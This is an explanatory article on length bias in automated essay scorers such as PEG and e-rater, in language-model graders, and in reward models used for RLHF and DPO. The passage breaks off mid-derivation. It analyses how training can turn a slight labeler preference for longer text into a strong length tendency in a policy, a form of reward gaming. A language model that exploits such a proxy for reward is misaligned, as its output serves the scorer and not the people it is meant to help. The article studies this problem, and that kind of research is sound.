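# Length bias in automated essay scorers and in learned reward models

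## How essay scorers and reward models turn text into a number

An essay scorer is software that scores a piece of writing, usually after its developers have fitted it to the scores human raters gave similar essays. Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s and is used in educational testing to cut the cost of grading exam papers in bulk. In machine learning, a reward model is a neural network that gives a number to a language model's response. Developers fit it to human or machine preferences, then use it to train language models or to select among their outputs. Reward models help turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant.

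Essay scorers and reward models have both tended to give longer texts higher scores. A scorer's length correlation is the observed association between a text's length and its score, whatever the cause. Its length bias is the part of its response to length that differences in quality don't justify. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how each kind of scorer produces its scores.

### Fitting an essay scorer

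Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) describes his procedure, which later engines kept in outline. At least four teachers independently rated the overall quality of each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Page's team guessed which measurable properties of a text might correlate with those ratings, wrote routines to count them, and had clerks type the essays onto punched cards. The program reduced each essay to thirty numbers, such as its comma count. Multiple regression then found the weights for which a weighted sum of these numbers best fit the teachers' ratings. The program could then score a new essay without a human reader by counting the same properties and computing their weighted sum.

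Page coined the word "trin" for a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as the aptness of word choice. A computer usually cannot measure a trin directly, so it measures a "prox", Page's word for an approximation or correlate of a trin. One example is the proportion of words in the essay that do not appear on a stored list of common ones. Shermis and Burstein (2003), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, compare trins and proxes to the latent and observed variables of social science. The everyday word for a prox is "proxy".

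The regression can use a proxy that has little to do with why an essay is good. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order, which he thought crucial to a human reader. An essay with its sentences shuffled would presumably have received much the same score.

Designers of essay scorers can choose both the features and how to weight them. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, has used an engine called e-rater since 1999. Its first version used stepwise regression to pick the most predictive of more than sixty features for each set of essays. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, objected that because the features overlap heavily, this kind of fitting could make the same feature raise scores on one topic and lower them on another. Their second version has ten features, each tied to a recognizable dimension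 of writing such as grammar or organization. The engine standardizes each feature, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result to the mean and spread of a human rater's scores. Experts may set the weights by judgment, so the human scores no longer wholly determine how much each feature counts.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that since about 2016 many researchers have replaced hand-made lists of features with neural networks that learn features from the text. The newest approach gives a general-purpose language model the task and its context, without any fitting. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) describes the same shift and adds that evidence of the limits of language-model scoring is emerging.

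Engines fitted to human scores are still in large-scale use. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes one that processed about 9.7 million answers to the state's reading and language arts tests. Human scores replaced the engine's for just over a quarter of them. For essays, the developers fitted one model to the first rater's scores and another to the second rater's, and combined the outputs. They held out 15 percent of the human-scored answers to test the result.

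### Agreement, shared variance and partial correlation

Such a test usually reports two statistics, correlation and quadratic weighted kappa. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It doesn't depend on the scale, so an engine that gave every essay two points less than the human rater would still correlate perfectly with that rater. Such a shift would lower quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the distance between the two scores for each essay and compares the total with what chance would produce. Squaring makes a disagreement of three points weigh nine times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Texas Education Agency wants the engine's kappa with human scores to be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.

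Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that testing organizations commonly accept a kappa or correlation of 0.70 or more. The threshold is based on shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to 0.49, or roughly half.

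In Page's early results, the computer matched human judges, but by a low standard. He fitted weights on 138 essays and used them to score 138 others by different students. The computer's scores correlated with those of four human judges at between 0.48 and 0.53, while the humans' scores correlated with one another at between 0.44 and 0.61. Page concluded, correctly, that the five judges were for practical purposes indistinguishable, but two raters whose scores correlate at 0.50 share only a quarter of their variance.

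Attali and Burstein point out that noise in the human ratings also limits how closely any engine can match those ratings. Under the standard correction that Casabianca and colleagues give, an engine that reproduced the average of infinitely many of these raters would still correlate at only about 0.71 with a single rater.

A high correlation with human scores does not show which features produced it. Researchers often use partial correlation to investigate this. Suppose that in a set of essays, the engine's scores correlate with the human scores at 0.75, the human scores correlate with word count at 0.65, and the engine's scores correlate with word count at 0.85. The engine's scores then account for about 56 percent of the variance in the human scores, and word count alone accounts for about 42 percent.

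To hold length constant, one predicts the engine's score and the human score from word count, keeps what each prediction misses, and correlates the leftovers. The formula does this in one step:

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.85 \times 0.65}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.85^2)(1 - 0.65^2)}} \approx 0.49$$

Squaring 0.49 gives about 0.24, so the engine accounts for about 24 percent of the variance in human scores that word count leaves unexplained, or about 14 percent of the total variance. In this invented example, a scorer that used only length would have achieved most of the engine's agreement with the human scores. This doesn't show that the engine is biased, because if the longer essays really were better, holding length constant removes real information about quality along with anything spurious.

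### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People who label data for language models often compare responses instead of grading them. In the usual procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, a language model produces two responses to the same prompt and a human labeler picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to hidden scores. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

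$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent.

To fit the reward model, developers often start from a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the network to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the labelers' choices. For each pair, they minimize the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response has a much higher reward than the other, and large when it has the lower reward.

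The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the formula's output, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, whereas a 3 on a six-point essay scale corresponds to a description in the scoring guide. The data also do not record why a labeler chose a response, so a choice based on accuracy looks the same as one based on polish.

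The preferences used to train reward models do not always come from people hired to judge. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets. The first held human judgments of long answers to questions, and the second took its preferences from upvotes on technical forum posts. In the third, a language model wrote both responses, and the one written under an instruction to be unhelpful, or a similar cue, was labeled as worse.

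### Training a policy on the reward

The language model that developers train to produce high-reward responses is called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy $\pi$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

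The expectation is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The subtracted term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage. In practice, training subtracts from each response's reward $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues justify this penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

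The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and some feature gives one of them 0.2 more reward, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a labeler would choose that response only 55 times in 100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy produces it more than seven times as often as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used in their standard runs, the ratio is nearly 150 to one. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it can still turn a slight preference among labelers into a strong tendency in the policy.

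Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for the reward, which gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, and so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry loss yields a loss that refers only to the policy and the reference model:

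$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores new responses as the policy changes. The extent of their equivalence is debatable, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats it as dependent on an implicit assumption. Training a policy on preferences by either method is called preference optimization.

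### Automated judges

Developers also need to know whether the trained policy is better than the one they started with. Because human evaluation is slow, many use an automated judge, a language model asked to score a response or to choose between two. A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons its responses win against another policy's. Singhal and colleagues, for instance, used a published system that queries twelve simulated "annotators", all built on OpenAI models, on 500 held-out prompts for each task.

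Like the newest essay scorers, an automated judge follows instructions written by its users instead of being fitted to a set of human scores. Human judgments still influence it indirectly, because the underlying model has usually been trained with preference optimization.

### What the fitting rewards

Essay engines and reward models are both fitted to predict human judgments of text, so any feature that helps the prediction can enter the score. The feature may be the quality the raters had in mind or something that merely accompanied it in the essays or responses they saw, and the fitting procedure can't separate the two. In a chapter in Shermis and Burstein, Page defends this arrangement by arguing that the true quality of an essay is what human judges say it is, and that enough judges will average out one another's quirks. Averaging does remove individual quirks, but it doesn't remove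 habits that most of the judges share.

An outsider can find such a bias more easily in an essay scorer like e-rater than in a reward model. E-rater's designers can list the weight of every feature and override any weight they dislike. A reward model has millions or billions of parameters and no list of named features, so researchers have to infer what changes its score by comparing the scores it gives to different texts.

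## How word count enters the scores of PEG, e-rater and later engines

Word count can affect an essay score directly, as a weighted feature, or indirectly, through other features that increase with essay length. A direct effect is easy to see in a list of the weights, but an indirect effect is harder to find because a count of commas or supporting ideas looks like a measure of something other than length.

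### Project Essay Grade

PEG's first model used essay length as one of its thirty proxies. Page published all thirty, with each one's correlation with the teachers' ratings and its weight in the regression. Length correlated with the ratings at 0.32, only the fifth-strongest correlation among the proxies.

| Proxy | Correlation with ratings | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of word lengths (standard deviation) | 0.53 | 0.30 |
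| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The weights are standardized, so a weight of 0.32 means the predicted rating rises by 0.32 standard deviations when length rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay fixed. By this measure, length counts for more than any other proxy. The three vocabulary proxies overlap, since an essay with many long words tends to have few common ones, and the regression divides their shared contribution among their weights.

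It is also informative that length has the same figure in both columns. In any regression of this kind, a feature's correlation with the ratings equals its own weight plus whatever it picks up through its correlations with the other features:

$$r_{\text{length}} = b_{\text{length}} + \sum_{j} b_j \, r_{j,\text{length}}$$

Here $b$ is a weight, and the sum runs over the other twenty-nine proxies. Since 0.32 appears on both sides, the sum must be about zero. Some of those proxies surely grew with length, but their weighted total did not, so length entered this model almost entirely through its own term.

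The table also lets us estimate how much of the fit came from length. Multiplying each proxy's correlation by its weight and adding up the thirty products gives the share of variance the model explains, 0.50. Length accounts for 0.10 of the 0.50, and the spread of word lengths accounts for 0.16. These figures are rough because there is no unique way to divide explained variance among overlapping features.

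A length correlation of 0.32 is low compared with those in studies from the 2000s onward, which often exceed 0.7. The gap is more likely to come from the conditions under which students write than from noise in the ratings. Page's four human judges correlated with one another at about 0.55 on average, so correcting for the noise left in their mean score would raise 0.32 only to about 0.35.

Page's 0.32 is also a correlation "after transformation". The program put its raw counts through some simple transformations before the regression, and the 1967 paper doesn't specify the one for length. A common account has PEG using the fourth root of the word count. The paper neither confirms this nor rules it out, but it is easy to see what such a transformation would do. The fourth root of 100 is 3.16, and that of 200 is 3.76, so the second hundred words add 0.60. Going from 400 to 500 words adds only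 0.26. In general an extra word adds about

$$\frac{d}{dw}\, w^{1/4} = \tfrac{1}{4}\, w^{-3/4}$$

so a word added to a 400-word essay counts for roughly a third as much as one added to a 100-word essay.

Taking the fourth root of the word count makes sense if raters see a large difference between half a page and a full page but a small one between four pages and four and a half. It would make the relationship between length and ratings more linear and so raise the correlation. But the fourth root never levels off, so extra words would keep raising the score at any length. The choice of curve may not have mattered much for accuracy. Page reports that his colleague Dieter Paulus studied curved relationships between proxies and ratings and concluded that much elaborate statistical tuning might be a waste of time.

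The paper also reports that some of the students wrote a second essay about a month after the first, and that their word counts on the two occasions correlated at 0.55. Writing at length was therefore a fairly stable habit. In 1966 Page's group also had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays for ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same thirty proxies predicted creativity slightly better than mechanics, with multiple correlations of 0.71 and 0.69. None of the proxies measures originality, so they must have predicted creativity through whatever tends to accompany it, or through a general impression that affected the teachers' ratings of every trait.

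Page revived PEG in the 1990s. Education Week (1995) reported a trial on 1,314 essays, each rated by at least two human judges. The researchers used 1,014 of the essays to tune the program. The newspaper gave length as an example of a proxy, explaining that raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. We don't know how much weight length had by then, since the later PEG used dozens of features that its developers mostly did not disclose.

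### E-rater before version 2

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) examined simple text measures before it put e-rater into use. In *Scoring Essays Automatically Using Surface Features*, Kaplan, Wolff and colleagues (1998) listed total word count among an essay's nonlinguistic surface features, along with sentence length and word length.

In *Beyond Essay Length*, published by ETS five years after e-rater's launch, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) compared two versions of the engine on essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The earlier version, e-rater99, explained little of the variance in human readers' scores beyond what essay length already predicted. The later version, e-rater01, explained significantly more and depended less on length. Chodorow and Burstein attribute the improvement to its heavier use of measures of topical content and of vocabulary complexity and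 diversity.

Human readers and e-rater01 produced the same pattern of score differences among test takers whose native languages were Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, and the pattern remained after controlling for length. This is some evidence that e-rater01 scored more than length. It is weaker evidence that either set of scores was fair, because both could share a bias unrelated to length.

An engine can depend on length without having a length feature. Attali and Burstein (2004), in *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0*, examined e-rater 1.3, which drew on about fifty features and usually kept eight to twelve for each essay topic. They found that some of these features implicitly measured the number of words.

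Raw counts reflect essay length almost automatically. Suppose two students both use a linking word, such as "however", once every 25 words. The student who writes 500 words gets a count of 20, and the one who writes 250 gets 10. The count is the rate multiplied by the length, so if students differ more in how much they write than in how often they use linking words, the count mostly measures length. Stepwise regression keeps whatever predicts the human scores, so it will tend to keep such features.

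### Length as a controlled feature

In e-rater version 2.0, ETS tried to separate essay length from the other features. It replaced error counts with errors per word, and the count of different words with the ratio of different words to total words. It then made essay length a separate feature so that designers could set its weight instead of leaving it to the regression.

The tests covered 64 topics and almost 18,000 essays, from students in grades 6 to 12 and from people taking the TOEFL or the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT). Length correlated with the average of two human scores at between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on the program, and at 0.78 overall, which corresponds to about 61 percent of the variance. The next best feature correlated at 0.65 overall.

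An unconstrained regression gives a feature like that a very large weight. The designers instead fixed its share of the total weight in advance and measured agreement with human scores for each share they tried. These results are for GMAT essays, scored by a twelve-feature model trained without any essays on the topic being scored. In the "argument" task the student criticizes a flawed argument, and in the "issue" task the student takes a position.

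| Share of weight given to length | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kappa, argument essays | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Kappa, issue essays | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

(These appear to be plain kappas, which give no credit for near misses, so they run lower than quadratic weighted ones.)

Giving length 10 percent of the weight raised kappa by 0.02 or 0.03, and going beyond 20 or 30 percent added little. Surprisingly, setting its weight to zero (the first column) lowered kappa by no more than 0.05, even though length was by far the best single predictor. The most likely explanation is that the other features still contained most of the information about length, despite the effort to remove it.

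### How length returns through organization and development

Two of those features come from a program that labels parts of an essay by their function, such as thesis, main idea, supporting idea or conclusion. An unbroken run of sentences with the same label is a discourse element. One feature counts how many of the eight elements expected in a standard five-paragraph essay are present: a thesis, three main points, support for each point, and a conclusion. A fourth main point does not raise the count. The other feature is the average length, in words, of the essay's discourse elements.

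The names of these features changed between papers. In the 2004 paper, "development" is the feature based on the count, and "average element length" is the other. When Attali and Burstein described version 2 again in 2006, they called the count feature "organization" and used "development" for the average length. The weights for "development" in the two papers therefore apply to different features.

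By 2006 the explicit length feature had gone. The paper says that great care went into making the measures relatively independent of essay length. Organization and development, which had the highest weights, are nevertheless the two factors of a word count:

$$\text{number of elements} \times \text{average words per element} \approx \text{words in the essay}$$

An essay with eight elements of 45 words each has 360 words. In the 2004 data, the typical essay had five of the eight expected elements, and elements averaged 47.3 words. The same calculation gives about 237 words, a little below the actual mean of 264, partly because the element count leaves out introductory material and surplus points.

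E-rater adds its features instead of multiplying them, but for essays near the average a sum can do much the same job. With $N$ elements of average length $L$, small changes in the word count $W$ follow

$$\Delta W \approx L\,\Delta N + N\,\Delta L$$

In the 2004 data, the number of elements has a standard deviation of 2.4, which at 47.3 words per element is about 114 words. Average element length has a standard deviation of 26.3 words, or about 132 words over five elements. Because these two totals are close, adding the standardized features with roughly equal weights approximates word count.

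The regression weights suggest that the model uses the pair in this way. With the explicit length feature left out, the element count received 26 percent of the total weight and average element length 14 percent, the two largest shares. Average element length has an overall correlation of only 0.17 with human scores, while the style feature correlates at 0.55 but received only 10 percent of the weight. A weakly correlated feature can get a large weight when it adds information that the other features lack. A high average alone can come from a long, well-developed essay or from a single shapeless block of text, but for a given number of elements, a higher average means more words.

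ETS's own researchers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a prominent critic of automated scoring, describes a 2008 report by Yigal Attali and Donald Powers. According to Perelman, they found both features so strongly correlated with word count that they could use essay length in place of the two. He concludes that e-rater equates length with development, and that automated scores in general are largely a function of length.

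E-rater's two features, the number of elements and their average length, can separate essays of the same length, so the broader conclusion goes too far for its design. Take two 360-word essays, one with eight elements of 45 words and the other with four of 90. The first is about 1.7 standard deviations ahead on the number of elements and about 1.7 behind on average length. It gets the higher score because the number of elements has a weight of 26 percent and average length only 14 percent. But if length could replace both features with little loss, such differences can't have contributed much to the scores of real essays. The overlap also doesn't establish how much of the length correlation is bias, since good development normally takes words. It does mean that a high weight on "development" is no evidence that an engine measures more than length.

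### Ratios that still depend on length

Dividing by the number of words does not always remove length either. Many essays contain no errors of a given type, which leaves a pile of zeros that is awkward to handle statistically. The 2006 version therefore adds one to each error count before dividing by the word count, and then takes the logarithm. For an essay of $W$ words with $e$ errors, the adjusted rate is

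$$\frac{e + 1}{W} = \frac{e}{W} + \frac{1}{W}$$

The second term depends on length alone. A flawless essay of 150 words gets an adjusted rate of 1/150, and a flawless essay of 450 words gets 1/450, so the shorter one appears to have three times the error rate. Attali and Burstein point out that short error-free essays score worse than long ones on this measure. The correction applies to four of the ten features: grammar, usage, mechanics and style. It can be defended because a long text without mistakes is better evidence of skill than a short one, but it is another way that extra words raise a score.

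E-rater 2.0 also used a vocabulary ratio, the proportion of different words in an essay. In the 2004 data, this ratio correlates negatively with human scores in every program, at between −0.28 and −0.49, although one would expect better writers to use a higher proportion of different words. Essays with the top score average only three-quarters of the ratio of those with the bottom score. Length is probably the reason, because any writer repeats "the", "of" and the words of the topic, so the ratio falls as a text gets longer. Version 2.0 reversed the sign of negatively correlated features, so a lower ratio raised the score. The 2006 version, which has ten features, no longer includes the ratio.

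E-rater's measures of topical vocabulary are less sensitive to length. E-rater represents an essay as a list of word weights and computes the cosine between that list and a similar one for essays at each score level. The weights use relative frequencies, so repeating the whole essay would not change the cosine. A longer essay can still match the best essays more closely if it uses more of the relevant vocabulary. However, these measures carried only about 15 percent of the weight in the 2006 models.

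### What a length-only baseline can and can't rule out

The influence of word count on scores makes ordinary agreement statistics hard to interpret. In 2006 Attali and Burstein wrote that a scorer using only essay length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another. Length alone is not a valid test of writing, so they argued that agreement on single essays is not enough to validate any engine. They preferred to compare scores across different essays by the same student, reasoning that a sound measure of writing ability should be consistent from one topic to the next.

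Word count does well on that test too. The 2004 paper reports results for almost 2,000 students who wrote at least two essays. A single human rater's scores on the two essays correlated at 0.50, and e-rater's at 0.60. Word count alone correlated at 0.56, close to the 0.55 that Page found four decades earlier. It was also the most reliable of the twelve features, ahead of the element count at 0.48 and far ahead of the grammar feature at 0.07. Length is therefore more consistent across topics than most of the features that appear to measure writing skill.

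Training an engine on separate human scores for each quality of writing would not necessarily reduce the influence of length. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) collected overall scores and ratings on six dimensions of writing for essays on two TOEFL topics. All the ratings correlated highly, which Lee and colleagues attribute largely to the effect of essay length on both the overall and the dimension scores. If a rater's organization scores rise with length, the scores of an engine that reproduces them accurately will too.

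### Engines with undisclosed features

Much less is known about e-rater's two main commercial rivals of the period. Attali and Burstein describe IntelliMetric, from Vantage Technologies, as a blend of several expert systems using hundreds of undisclosed features. The Intelligent Essay Assessor, which Pearson sells, relies on latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that summarizes how words occur together across documents. Its developers have suggested that content is the most important component of its scores. These descriptions come from employees of ETS, a competitor, but they agree with Perelman, a critic of ETS, who says he concentrated on e-rater because ETS had disclosed more than the other two companies. He says his criticism "probably" applies to their engines too.

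Developers of both engines contributed chapters to the handbook edited by Shermis and Burstein. In 2001, IntelliMetric's developer reported that its scores correlated with multiple-choice writing tests and with teachers' judgments about as well as human essay scores did. Multiple-choice tests have no essay length to measure, so the correlation with them is better evidence than agreement with essay raters. It doesn't show how much word count contributes to the scores, however, because students who know more about writing may also write more.

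IntelliMetric's features and weights are undisclosed, so we cannot judge from them how much its scores depend on length. Slightly more is known about engines that use latent semantic analysis. Comparing content by cosine need not favor longer texts, for the same reason that e-rater's vocabulary measures need not, but the final score also depends on how the engine combines content with everything else. Customers could check an engine's reliance on length without learning any trade secrets. They could take a few hundred essays scored by both humans and the engine, then compute the partial correlation between the two sets of scores with word count held constant.

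### Language models as graders

Two studies from 2026 compared essays' word counts with the scores that openly available language models gave them. Neither study included the leading proprietary systems, so the results may not hold for the strongest graders now in use.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five models score essays using instructions but no scored examples. Their largest dataset, ASAP 2.0, contains 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. The other two, DREsS and ELLIPSE, contain essays by English learners, with separate scores for several traits. The study reports length correlations only for the best-performing model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

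| Dataset | Human scores and word count | Llama 3.1 70B scores and word count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, the model's scores correlate with word count less than human scores do (0.47 compared with 0.71), apparently because the model is less responsive to everything that human raters respond to. When the model had the full rubric, its quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.60. Its scores also had nearly the same mean and spread as the human ones, so the ordinary correlation must be about 0.6 as well. If a grader copied the human scores and added random noise until the correlation dropped to 0.6, its scores would correlate with word count at 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.43, slightly below the model's 0.47. Among essays with the same human score, the partial correlation between the model's score and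 length is about 0.07, close to zero and slightly in favor of longer essays. Kucia and colleagues interpret the ASAP 2.0 result as a sign that the model keeps more strictly to the rubric's content criteria and avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality, but the figures can be explained without that.

The ELLIPSE result is more worrying. The model's scores have nearly twice the correlation with word count that the human scores have, which could not happen if they were only a noisy copy of the human scores. Unless those human scores were very unreliable, the model was responding to length, or to something that goes with it, in a way the raters were not. Whether the model's scores or the raters' correlate more strongly with length evidently depends on the essays and the scoring scheme, so ASAP 2.0 does not show that language models are free of length bias.

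The second study tested much smaller models, small enough for a school to run on its own computer without sending student work elsewhere. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 1,199 essays from the original ASAP collection, which became a standard benchmark through a 2012 competition. They asked each model for either one overall score or separate trait scores, which they combined in two ways. This gave three scoring methods per model and twelve configurations in total.

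They also included a length-only baseline. For each topic it gives the shortest essay in the sample the lowest possible score and the longest essay the highest, and places the others in between in proportion to their word counts:

$$\text{score} = \text{lowest} + (\text{highest} - \text{lowest}) \times \frac{W - W_{\min}}{W_{\max} - W_{\min}}$$

This baseline reached a kappa of 0.523, averaged over the eight topics. The best language model reached 0.388, and two human raters agreed at 0.769. A baseline fitted to human scores would probably do better, because this formula doesn't use them and a single very long essay can push all the other scores toward the bottom of the scale. The formula needs the whole batch of essays to find the shortest and longest, but the best model configuration had the same advantage because it rescaled trait scores across the batch. Its kappa fell to 0.361 when the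 researchers fixed the rescaling on thirty separate essays per topic.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at signed error, which is the model's score minus the human score, as a fraction of the scale. This error fell as essays got longer in eleven of the twelve configurations. When asked for one overall score, the 1.5-billion-parameter model overrated the shortest quarter of essays by 0.22 of the scale and underrated the longest quarter by 0.07. Signed error can fall without a model underrating long essays. One model, for example, overrated short essays and scored the longest ones about right. Another underrated essays of every length.

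The study contrasts this pattern with the preference for long answers that researchers have found in large automated judges, and warns that students who write the most would lose the most. But the pattern may not come from a penalty for length. A grader that gave every essay the same middling score would also overrate short essays and underrate long ones, because human scores rise with length. The models were close to doing this when asked for a single score, with average kappas between 0.06 and 0.23. Asking for separate trait scores and rescaling the results raised agreement. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it also cut the drop in signed error between the shortest and longest essays from 0.29 of the scale to 0.05.

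## How reward models learn to prefer longer responses

A reward model takes in the prompt and the response as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no separate feature for length. It can still learn to use length if the longer response in its training pairs is labeled as better slightly more often than the shorter one. In the reward models that researchers examined in 2023, rewards correlated with length much more strongly than the labels did.

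### A small imbalance in the data

Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each of three datasets: WebGPT (about 19,600 pairs judged by people), Stack (100,000 pairs labeled by upvotes) and RLCD (40,000 machine-written pairs). They compared the labels with a baseline that always picks the longer response. They also sampled eight responses to each prompt and computed the correlation between reward and length within each set.

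| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Because each correlation compares responses to a single prompt, it can't come from some questions needing longer answers than others.

The length-only baseline is a poor predictor, and the reward models are not much better. On WebGPT, the baseline's accuracy is 5.7 percentage points above chance and the reward model's is 11.5 points above, so length alone achieves about half of the model's advantage. The share is 48 percent on Stack and 44 percent on RLCD.

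WebGPT has the smallest imbalance of the three datasets but the highest correlation, so the size of the imbalance does not determine the size of the correlation.

### How the imbalance becomes a weight

The algebra is simplest for a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyze the same regression for a simplified form of DPO, and their results also apply to this reward model. They call a feature spurious if it correlates with the labels in the training data but has no effect on a response's true quality.

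Each training pair changes the weight on length in proportion to

$$\left(1 - \sigma(\text{reward gap})\right) \times \text{length gap}$$

where both gaps are the preferred response's value minus the other's. At the start every reward gap is zero and the first factor is one half for every pair. The first step therefore moves the weight in proportion to the average length gap. If all gaps are the same size and the longer response wins 55.7 percent of the time, the average is 0.557 − 0.443, or 0.114 of a gap. This is small, but it is positive, and so the weight on length starts to rise immediately.

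Where the weight settles depends on what else the model can measure. Take a model with two features, quality and length, each scaled so that its average squared gap is 1. Solving the equilibrium conditions of Moya and colleagues for this case gives

$$w_{\text{length}} \approx \frac{2\,(\mu_{\text{length}} - \rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}})}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap in a feature, and $\rho$ measures how closely gaps in quality and length go together. The term $\rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}}$ is the length advantage that preferred responses would have if labelers cared only about quality and better responses happened to be longer. If this term accounts for the whole length advantage, the weight on length is zero, and a model that measured quality perfectly would ignore length even though the preferred responses in its training data were longer on average.

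The weight on length is positive if labelers prefer the longer of two equally good responses. It is also positive if the model measures quality poorly, because length then provides information about quality that the model otherwise lacks. The labels don't show which case applies, so the model must rely on patterns across many similar pairs, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

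The reward model's weight on length can also be negative. Suppose longer responses are usually better, but someone has balanced the data so that they win only half of their comparisons. When two responses are equal in quality, the longer one must then win less than half the time, so the fitted model subtracts reward for length. Moya and colleagues call this correlation leakage, and it occurs even when the spurious feature has no average advantage.

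### Why the correlation is larger than the imbalance

Correlation ignores scale, so if a reward model measured only length, its rewards would correlate perfectly with length even if the longest response scored only slightly higher than the shortest. The correlation therefore depends on how much else the model has learned as well as on the imbalance.

A rough calculation shows how high a correlation to expect. When gaps have a bell-shaped distribution, two rankings that agree on a share $a$ of pairs correlate at about $\sin(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2}))$. By this conversion, the WebGPT labels correlate with length at about 0.18 and with the model's rewards at about 0.35. If the rewards reflected everything that length reveals about the labels and no more, the partial correlation between length and labels with reward held constant would be zero, so

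$$r_{\text{reward, length}} = \frac{r_{\text{label, length}}}{r_{\text{label, reward}}} \approx \frac{0.18}{0.35} \approx 0.5$$

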